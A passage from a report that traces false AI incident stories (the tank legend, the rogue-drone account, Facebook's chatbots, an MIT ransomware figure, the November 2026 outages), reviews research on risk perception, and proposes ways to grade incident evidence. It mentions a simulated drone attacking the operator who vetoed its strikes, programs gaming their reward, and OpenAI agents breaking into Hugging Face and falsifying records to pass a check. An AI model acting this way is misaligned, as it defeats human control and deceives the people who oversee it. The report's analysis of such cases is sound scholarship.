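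Such terms vary even between reviews of the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Neither review concerned an incident, but both show how a disclosure rule can help readers learn that something is missing and how much it mattered. Readers still cannot check the conclusion for themselves.

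A company that investigates itself has the best access and the strongest reason to be lenient. Anthropic judged its models more harshly in its second account than in its first, so leniency is not inevitable, but the company still chose the questions and built the graders. OpenAI has also revised what it said publicly, adding that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, does not count such changes as failures, as long as each correction is dated and readers can still see the earlier version.

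## False and misattributed AI stories traced to their sources

Many widely repeated AI stories can be checked only by tracing the retellings back to whoever told them first. They leave no machine to examine, whereas investigators of the crashes at Spring and Tempe had a damaged car and its data. One famous story seems to have started with a critical comment a man made after a talk.

### The network that learned the weather

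In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find tanks hidden among trees. It sorted the first photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Someone eventually noticed that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and the rest on cloudy days.

The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected about twenty versions, and the details vary widely.

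| Told in | What the network was supposed to do | What it learned instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1992, article | Find tanks in woods | Tanks go with sunshine |
| 1998, web page | Find tanks in woods | Tanks go with clouds |
| 2002, university lecture | Tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in the 1991 Gulf War | Friendly tanks have better photographs |
| 2011, interview with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky | Find camouflaged tanks | One roll of film was darker |
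| 2017, The New York Times | Tell American tanks from Russian ones | American tanks go with sunshine |

Accounts of the first robot deaths contradict one another, like versions of the tank story, yet court opinions and official findings confirm that those people died. But nobody who tells the tank story names the researchers, the project or a report. Gwern and several others looked for a primary source for more than five years and found only people citing one another.

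The earliest printed version of the tank story that Gwern found is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI. The blogger jefftk also identified the article in *Detecting Tanks*. The article introduces the story as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells it in very similar words but omits that label, so the story reads as history.

The story probably grew out of an audience member's remark. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk, about fifty years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He told the speaker that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not mention in the email that anyone had tested the idea.

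Gwern thinks the talk described a real project at Philco-Ford, where Laveen Kanal and colleagues worked in 1962 and 1963 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If this was the project, Fredkin was probably wrong about it, because an early study for the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. But because the reports were classified, the researchers couldn't publish results that might have answered the criticism.

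This reconstruction is plausible but unproven, because it relies on a fifty-year-old memory and a guess about which talk Fredkin heard. The case against the tank story itself is stronger, because in sixty years nobody has produced a document that supports it, not even a declassified one. Nobody can establish the first of the four claims in an incident report, that the event happened.

People have kept repeating the story despite doubts. In 1994, a contributor to an online forum asked whether it was true or just "urban folklore", and at least two introductory books have since told it in full while calling it a myth or a probable legend.

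### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's report on the event by Robinson and Bridgewater, said that "one simulated test saw" an AI-enabled drone turn on its operator. In that account, the drone's task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human had the final say on each strike. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so it treated the human's refusals as obstacles and attacked the human.

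The Guardian (2023) reported on 1 June that this had happened in a virtual test staged by the US military, attributing the account to an official. Two days later it published a follow-up, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). The Society now said that Hamilton "misspoke". Its correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, describes the test as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton added, "We've never run that experiment".

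Verdict quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", and the rest of the quoted passage is also in the past tense, so Robinson and Bridgewater had not misheard a hypothetical. A careful editor could easily have accepted the story, since the man responsible for the Air Force's AI testing had told it in public.

Hamilton and the Air Force both denied that the test took place, and both had reasons to want the story gone. But the only evidence for the test was Hamilton's own account, which he withdrew. As with the tanks, the first claim, that an event occurred, fails, so there is no system or harm to assess.

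This correction was more successful than most. It came within days, and the Society added it to the original account. Willison (2023), who had quoted the passage on a popular blog, added an update to the same entry. It helped that there was a named speaker to ask and a single text to amend, both of which the tank story lacks.

### The chatbots with their own language

In 2017, researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory were training chatbots to negotiate with each other, and the bots drifted away from normal English. According to Fortune (2026), a bot might say "i i can i i i everything else" to ask for three items and offer the other bot the rest.

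In late July, the press reported that Facebook had shut the bots down, and many articles suggested the company was frightened. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected examples. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that "things got out of hand" and linked the case to Elon Musk's warnings about AI.

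The bots did develop a kind of shorthand, and the researchers stopped it because they wanted bots that could talk to people. The Express Tribune's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they started 'chatting'* includes this explanation from the researcher Mike Lewis, though its headline suggests something more alarming.

Lewis's colleague Dhruv Batra objected to the coverage in a post on 31 July, which Netimperative quotes. Batra wrote that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as "shutting down AI", or else every researcher who stops a program would be doing it. The evidence of Batra's and Lewis's motives comes mainly from the two of them, and both worked with Facebook. Their account is still easy to believe, because a negotiating bot that customers can't understand has no obvious use.

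The first two claims in the report are therefore true. The fourth is false because the bots had harmed nobody and there was no near miss for the researchers to stop. Readers had to infer the danger from the supposed panic at Facebook.

The Register published its debunking the day after Batra's post. Facebook issued no statement, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017). The false version was still familiar enough in February 2026 for Fortune to correct it in an article about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

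### Eighty per cent of ransomware attacks

Ransomware criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83 per cent of such attacks to criminals who used AI. Two of its four authors were affiliated with the MIT Sloan School of Management, and two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity firm.

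Their method was to label eight gangs "AI-enabled" and count every attack those gangs had made:

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272 attacks

2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83 per cent

The calculation doesn't depend on whether any particular attack involved AI. If a gang had used a chatbot once to polish an email, all its attacks that year would count.

The total of 2,811 is wrong too. Siegel and colleagues present it as the number of recorded ransomware events, but it is exactly the sum of the 2024 figures in their table of ten gangs. Besides the eight, the table includes Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. The 80 per cent is therefore the eight gangs' share of the attacks by these ten, with every other gang left out. The table's title also describes all ten as "AI Associated", which would make the share 100 per cent.

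There is little evidence that the eight gangs used AI. The main list gives one reference for each gang, and only two of the titles mention attackers using AI. One describes FunkSec as an alleged "top ransomware group powered by AI", but FunkSec accounted for less than 3 per cent of the attacks. The other describes Akira as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a forecast that cannot show what Akira did in 2024. Siegel and colleagues also cite general sources on criminals' use of AI, but they describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading attacks from 2017, as AI-powered.

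The claim became more emphatic as it spread. MIT Sloan publicised the result in a blog post, whose title appears in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) repeated the figure for security professionals and told them it "isn't theoretical".

| Where | What it says about the 80 per cent |
|---|---|
| The paper's analysis | "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" |
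| The paper's executive summary | "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" |
| MIT Sloan's blog post | Attacks "now use artificial intelligence" |
| Sivesind | Attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" |

Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that people who respond to attacks keep finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", Beaumont wrote. The responders' findings are better evidence than the gang labels because they come from individual attacks. But they mainly concern how criminals get in, and might miss a gang that used AI to write code or choose victims. They therefore give good reason to reject the 80 per cent figure, but weaker reason to conclude that the true figure was zero.

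MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the criticism and gave the blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine. By then the figure had been circulating for months. A copy marked as withdrawn, with the reason stated, would have been more useful to readers who had already seen the figure.

The attacks and the harm were real, but the claim that AI was involved lacked adequate support. Nobody has a reliable figure to replace that claim, and Mengesha and colleagues also found none for AI-enabled breaches at financial firms.

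### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit email, air traffic, banking and an intelligence agency's network, and many people suspected AI. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that some people assumed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had grounded flights because of a new AI tool. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a popular Facebook video that speculated about an "AI takeover" on 17 November.

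The explanations from the organisations and from officials were more ordinary.

| Outage | Stated cause | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A hidden software defect, exposed by maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand | None, according to Microsoft |
| FAA, 13 November | Replacement of copper wire with fibre flooded an older system with data | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | None |
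| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Maintenance, including security patches | Indirect |

The details come mainly from Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The Associated Press dates the Microsoft outage to 11 November, but Microsoft's own date is probably right, since *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) puts the outage on the Thursday before Friday the 13th.

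Most of these explanations come from the organisations whose systems failed, and some are only a phrase long. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained to ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". The FAA gave a more specific account on 1 December, when its head told a House committee that a contractor trying to solve a network problem had set off the failure (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). The outages and the disruption were real, so the first and fourth claims hold. The claim that AI caused them lacks evidence, but that does not disprove it.

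AI does have an indirect link to the NSA outage. AI tools now find security flaws quickly, and attackers can exploit a flaw once it is known. Organisations therefore hurry to install fixes, often on old systems, and some of those systems break. In October, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching that followed, including at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which could have included installing the patches.

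If AI hadn't found the flaws, the NSA would probably have had no such patch to install that month, so the outage may pass the but-for test. It might also fit the OECD's definition, which includes harm that the use of AI "indirectly" leads to. But no AI system malfunctioned, and leaving the flaws unpatched could have led to something worse than an outage.

Some journalists then applied the patching explanation too broadly. The headline of Kitson (2026), *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, attributes the whole wave to AI-driven fixes, and ABC News's headline does much the same. But the FAA's contractors were working on cables, and Microsoft's defect was in a network fix from the summer whose purpose the company has not specified. Clayton's statement to Congress more carefully attributed the outages to "maintenance and technical changes".

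The cluster of outages was also less unusual than it felt. Walker reports that Downdetector, a site where people log outages, received nearly six million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But the previous 30 days had only three major outages, when five would be typical. Whittaker (2026), who has covered cybersecurity for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that big outages are almost never cyberattacks.

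One real attack was in the news that month. A person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system. Nothing connects the breach to the outages.

### How the stories went wrong

In three of the five cases, people reported something hypothetical as fact. Fredkin offered an untested explanation, Hamilton described an imagined test, and Siegel and colleagues cited a forecast about Akira as a source for what it had already done. People can also mistake a deliberate demonstration for a real error. In 2016, researchers trained a program to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice the flaw. Gwern found a 2017 blog post that presents the flaw as a genuine mistake.

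Hedges are easily lost, even when nobody lies, because a sentence usually still makes sense without them. Hubert Dreyfus left out "legend of". The executive summary of the ransomware paper replaced "threat actors utilizing AI" with "AI", and later writers dropped "reported in Japan" from the account of Kenji Urada's death.

Copying makes a weak claim look well supported. Twenty books and lectures that repeat the tank story are no stronger evidence than their common source. Some versions add details, such as 200 photographs, half of which the researchers kept secret. These details suggest that somebody had seen the records, but they differ between versions, so at least some must be invented.

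False stories also spread more easily when they blame something people already suspect. The Facebook story broke days after Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled publicly about the dangers of AI. After the crash at Spring, the police statement that nobody had been driving fitted existing worries about Tesla's Autopilot. A rogue machine also makes a more interesting story than details like a bent steering wheel or a new cable in Arkansas.

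False stories about AI can spread when the organizations involved don't explain what happened. The Army classified Kanal's reports, and Facebook made no statement. During Microsoft's outage, speculative posts nearly tripled on the second day, according to data Sabin cites from the monitoring firm PeakMetrics. The lack of an explanation may have contributed, but a longer outage also gives more people a reason to post.

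Sabin partly blames automated accounts, which wrote roughly 30 per cent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about the outages. During the outage at the software company Workday, suspected bots wrote 34 per cent of the conspiratorial posts, somewhat more than their 27 per cent share of the other posts. About two thirds of the conspiratorial posts came from accounts that PeakMetrics did not suspect of being bots.

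### What a false story can still illustrate

According to the 1998 web page about the tank story, the story might be apocryphal, "but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates a real problem. Hamilton defended the drone story similarly, arguing that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

Both kinds of failure in these stories do happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has described a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed one box of specimens at a time, each holding a single class, and the alcohol in which the specimens were kept formed different bubbles on different days. The program did surprisingly well, but a map of the image areas it used showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. As in the drone story, software that learns by collecting points often finds ways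 to collect them that its designers didn't want. In a boat-racing game, one program went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race.

A lecturer can reasonably use the tank or drone story to explain a type of failure, provided the audience knows it is invented. An invented story isn't evidence that such a failure has happened, and it is unfair to the Army or the Air Force if listeners believe it.

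Real cases are usually better for teaching as well. Dietterich's account includes the cause, how he found it and a remedy, photographing the specimens in random order. Gwern adds that researchers who build tools to detect such errors need real examples to test them on, and that a funny story about tanks makes failures seem easy to spot. Real cases also contain details few people would invent. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified their records to satisfy a check that did not exist.

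People who hear that the tank story is a legend may wrongly conclude that the failure it describes doesn't happen. Dietterich knew the story and thought it might be apocryphal, but his team still made the mistake it describes. Good examples of true AI incidents dismissed as folklore are hard to find, perhaps because people stop investigating a report once they decide it is a myth.

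## What experiments and surveys show about anecdotes and perceived risk

A false story about AI could distort people's sense of risk by making a rare failure seem common, by continuing to influence them after a correction, or by making them distrust unrelated AI systems. Psychologists have studied each of these effects, but often with topics other than AI, such as causes of death and warehouse fires. There seems to be no experiment in which people read an apocryphal AI story, learned that it was false, and then rated the risks of AI. Any conclusion about how the tank story or the rogue drone story affects perceived risk is therefore an inference from related research.

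### Judged and actual causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested how well Americans knew what kills people. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair was more common. People usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, yet only about a fifth of each group chose stroke. Most of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

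Other students estimated the number of deaths per year. One group, told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, gave these average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers):

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
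| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The students generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones of similar frequency. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but the students' estimate for diabetes was only a quarter of their estimate for homicide.

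The researchers compared these errors with 184 days of coverage in the local newspaper, which reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Students tended to overestimate the causes of death that appeared most often in the newspaper, relative to others that were about as common, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 in the two groups.

This fits the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. But a correlation can't show that the newspaper caused the errors, because editors and readers may find the same deaths memorable. In a final experiment, participants who were told about these biases and asked to avoid them could not correct for them.

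### Repetition and availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how such a misperception could spread through a society. Somebody expresses a fear, and others adopt it, partly because they assume that people who share it know something. Some also keep their doubts to themselves to avoid disapproval. The more people talk about the danger, the more easily examples come to mind, and the more plausible the danger seems. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" may try to start such a cascade to advance their agenda. The result can be beneficial if the danger is real and neglected.

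The claim that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks spread in a similar way. Later writers seem to have trusted MIT's name instead of checking how the researchers reached the figure. But outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone kept quiet about their doubts, so the case fits only part of the theory.

Experiments support one part of this account, the effect of repetition. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate a statement as more truthful when they have seen it before. The average rating rose by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would score higher than about 64 per cent of new ones. The effect is small and varied a lot between studies, but a famous story is repeated many times.

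### What a correction undoes

*The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a common experiment in which people read that flammable material probably caused a warehouse fire. Some of them then learn that the place where the material was supposedly stored was empty. Many who read this correction still draw on the false explanation when asked about the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

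*Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* reviews one explanation, that a correction can leave a gap in the story. The warehouse still burned down, and without another cause, people fall back on the one they know. If this is right, misattributions may be harder to correct than apocryphal cases. After the Tesla crash at Spring, people still needed an explanation for the empty driver's seat, which the NTSB's report provided. If the drone test never took place, there is nothing left to explain. Nobody seems to have tested this difference with AI stories.

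Researchers can measure how much a correction achieved by comparing people who received it with people who saw only the false claim. They can also measure how much of the claim's influence remains by comparing corrected people with people who never saw the claim, as described in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies and found that corrections did not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation, though the remaining influence was very small on average, at a correlation of −0.05.

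Readers can easily confuse the two measures, as a later dispute shows. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of misinformation about science and concluded that attempts to debunk it were unsuccessful on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this result came from pooling the two measures.

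Suppose people put the chance of an accident with Acme's arm at 20 per cent. A false report raises their estimate to 60 per cent, and a correction lowers it to 40. The correction has removed 20 points of the increase, and 20 remain. Counting the points removed as positive and the points remaining as negative gives an average of zero, even though the correction reversed half the increase.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the measures in the same data and found an effect of 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, put the correction effect at 0.39. They defended pooling the measures on the grounds that most experiments reported only one of them and that each set of experiments seemed to have its own publication bias. Researchers who study corrections may avoid publishing failed corrections, while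 those who study persistence may avoid publishing cases where little false belief remained.

Both teams agree that corrections work to some extent. Simmons advises against citing any of the averages because the studies are too different, so the studies are best read as evidence that corrections reduce false belief but don't eliminate it. The teams also disagreed about how other researchers had used the 2023 result. Among the same 52 papers, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that cited it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracin counted six.

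The circumstances of a correction may matter more than the average effect. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction came late. All three conditions applied to the crash at Spring, where the police made the original claim, the press repeated it, and the final report came 22 months later. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, as Colonel Hamilton's did when he withdrew his drone story within days. Laboratory studies may also overstate how well corrections work, since Walter and Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell* found that real-world misinformation was harder to correct than claims invented for an experiment.

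### From one failed algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the most direct evidence about AI failures, from 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. Other studies used the same design with different public services.

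| Failure and participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud checks, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, with an error rate given | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Family benefits, parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
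| Consumer complaints, online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to people's belief that algorithms are very similar to one another. When they told participants that the states' algorithms had little in common, the ratings for algorithms and people no longer differed significantly. The same happened when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. Knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, had no detectable effect.

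None of these six studies included a group that had not read about a failure, so they show that people expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the story had lowered their trust. Some participants may have expected algorithms to do worse from the start. The study of unemployment benefits included a statement that 35 to 40 per cent of calculations were wrong, which was meant to address this, but it did not give separate rates for algorithms and people.

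Generalising from one algorithm to another is sometimes reasonable. If Arkansas and Kentucky bought the same software, a fault in one state's system would be good evidence about the other's. Longoni and colleagues think such similarity is unlikely because agencies use many different contractors or build their own systems. Readers of a short news story usually can't tell whether two agencies use similar systems.

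The design also comes close to testing misattribution. The first three stories in the table were adapted from news reports about real automated systems, so participants who read about a human error were reading a misattributed version. In those studies, changing the source of the error changed what participants expected of the next algorithm or person by about half a point. Nobody corrected the story before participants answered, so the studies do not show whether the effect would persist after a correction.

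The type of failure may matter too. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of an experimental study which found that people judge AI by what humans find difficult, and infer too much about its general ability when it fails at something easy for a person. They may therefore lose too much trust in a chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word, and gain too much in one that solves a hard equation.

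### Who gets the blame for a crash

People who trust a machine less do not necessarily blame it more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports on experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues on cars in which a person and the software share control. Participants put more blame on whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the person more. According to IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that drivers of partially automated cars received most of the blame even when they could not reasonably have prevented the crash.

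Experiments that compare a fully automated car with a human driver can produce the opposite result, with people blaming the machine more for the same actions. The two findings are compatible because a fully automated car has no human driver to blame. The Uber crash in Tempe did involve a human operator. Both she and the software had failed, and prosecutors charged only her. They had evidence of her negligence, so their decision does not show that they were biased toward blaming the human.

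Blame and trust are also different judgements. Someone can hold the driver responsible for a crash and still refuse to ride in that model of car.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics of AI companies argue that stories about human extinction distract the public from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

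The catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

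Survey respondents who were not prompted by headlines considered present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than catastrophe, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They expected the two kinds of harm to be about equally serious if they occurred. The samples came from an online panel in the first half of 2024, so the levels of concern may have changed since.

Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of only a few headlines. Judging by the study's description of its themes, most of these made no claim that depended on a single case. Months of coverage could have a larger effect, or people could get used to it. The result also applies to individual opinions, and a person can have more than one worry at a time. The experiments did not test how a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry, or an editor with one front page, chooses between them.

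### How a false case can coexist with an underestimated risk

It is tempting to conclude that if some well-known AI stories are false, people must overestimate the danger. The figures on causes of death show why this doesn't follow. Students gave homicide twice as high an estimate as its frequency would predict from their other answers, yet the estimate was still less than half the true number. They overestimated homicide in comparison with other causes and underestimated it in absolute terms. (The absolute figures depended partly on the starting point. Students whose only reference figure was 1,000 deaths from electrocution put homicides at 3,691.)

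Removing false reports of AI incidents can likewise make a reader's estimate of the total less accurate. Suppose the press reports that AI-guided robot arms crushed ten hands in a year, but two of the reports are false and another 40 such injuries never reach the press. The true total is 48. A reader who accepts the press count believes there were ten injuries, and one who removes the false reports believes there were eight, which is further from the truth. The correction is still worth making because it improves what people know about those two cases, but it cannot reveal the 40 unreported injuries.

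News outlets cover dramatic AI failures more than slow ones, much as they cover homicides more than diabetes. Mengesha and colleagues point out that databases built from news reports have the same imbalance. A benefits system that underpays thousands of people by a small amount may therefore never appear in them. A false story can draw attention to the wrong kind of risk even if the public's overall concern is too low.

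People could also overestimate the risk. If an AI product is used a billion times a day and almost never causes harm, a handful of vivid cases, true or false, could make it seem far more dangerous than it is. Which error is larger for a given product depends on how much harm goes unrecorded, and nobody has a good estimate of that for most AI systems.

### From public belief to law

A false story can do harm even if it doesn't change any law. In three of their studies, Longoni and colleagues asked people whether they would apply for a public service if they needed it. People who had read about an algorithm's failure, and would now be dealing with another algorithm, were less willing to apply than those who had read about a person's failure, by about half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. These were stated intentions, but if people acted on them after a false report, some would go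 without money they were entitled to.

It is much harder to show that a false case led to a law. This requires showing that the case was false, that lawmakers relied on it, and that they probably would not have acted without it, which is the but-for test again. There is no good evidence that the stories about tanks, the drone, Facebook's chatbots or AI-driven ransomware meet this test for any law or rule.

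The crash at Spring is a more plausible candidate because of its timing. NHTSA issued its order on crashes with driving automation about two months later, when many people still believed that nobody had been driving. The story may have added to the pressure on the agency. But NHTSA needed better data regardless of who had been driving at Spring, because its existing reports did not identify vehicles with driving automation.

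After the Westfield school case, two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against AI-generated nude images, although the police recovered no such images. The reports may well have been true. Even if they were false, they could at most have helped revive a bill that already existed. By contrast, Japan's 1983 rules on industrial robots followed confirmed deaths.

The lack of a proven example is only weak evidence that false stories do not influence policy, because lawmakers usually cite several cases and seldom record which one persuaded them. A false story could also affect which problems they discuss first, and the text of a law would not show this.

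Policy can also do too little. Iyad Rahwan, one of Awad's co-authors, warned in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's account that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology when a human shared control. He suggested that regulators might have to set safety rules themselves, because lawsuits alone could let manufacturers off too lightly.

Kuran and Sunstein were more worried about excessive public fear. They proposed better protection for civil servants against mass demands for regulation, and an easily accessible scientific database so that people would depend less on popular impressions of risk. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, later criticised Sunstein's case for giving such decisions to insulated experts, arguing that it neglected how cultural values shape what people fear. (Slovic had also worked on the 1978 study of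 causes of death.)

The proposed database would be useful whichever side is right, because people who disagree about values still need the same facts. Today's AI incident archives cannot fully provide those facts, because they take most of their cases from the news. Someone who uses them to check an impression they got from the press will often find the same stories again.

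## Evidentiary standards that could be applied to AI incidents

AI incident archives would be a better check on press coverage if readers could see how strong the evidence for each case was. Medicine, military intelligence and computer security also deal with single reports that nobody can fully verify. Each field has its own way of recording doubt, and parts of all three would work for AI incidents.

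### Grading a suspected drug reaction

A patient who gets a rash after taking a new tablet may be reacting to the drug, to an infection or to something else. Zaki (2011), in *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales*, describes the two scales doctors most often use for such cases and urges a medical journal to apply one of them to the reports it publishes. One of the two scales is the WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden.

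| Category | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else can explain the reaction, it responds plausibly when the patient stops the drug, and it is a recognised type of reaction; if necessary, it returns when the patient takes the drug again |
| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping the drug is reasonable |
| Possible | Timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the reaction |
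| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | More data are needed or under examination |
| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

The last two categories would be especially useful for AI. While the NTSB was still examining the Tesla from the crash at Spring, Autopilot's role would have been "conditional". If a company has deleted its logs, its system's role may be permanently "unassessable". If an archive uses "allegedly" for both cases, readers can't tell which one is worth checking again later.

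The other scale comes from *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981). The rater answers ten questions and adds up the points. An answer of "don't know" scores zero. The right-hand column below gives a rough AI counterpart to each question.

| Question about the drug | Yes | No | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Has this system failed in this way before? |
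| Did the reaction come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the harm come after the system acted? |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Did the harm stop when someone switched the system off? |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Does the failure recur when someone replays the input? |
| Could something else alone have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Could a person or another machine alone have caused it? |
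| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Does it also happen with the system replaced or disabled? |
| Was the drug in the blood at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | Do logs show the system giving a dangerous command? |
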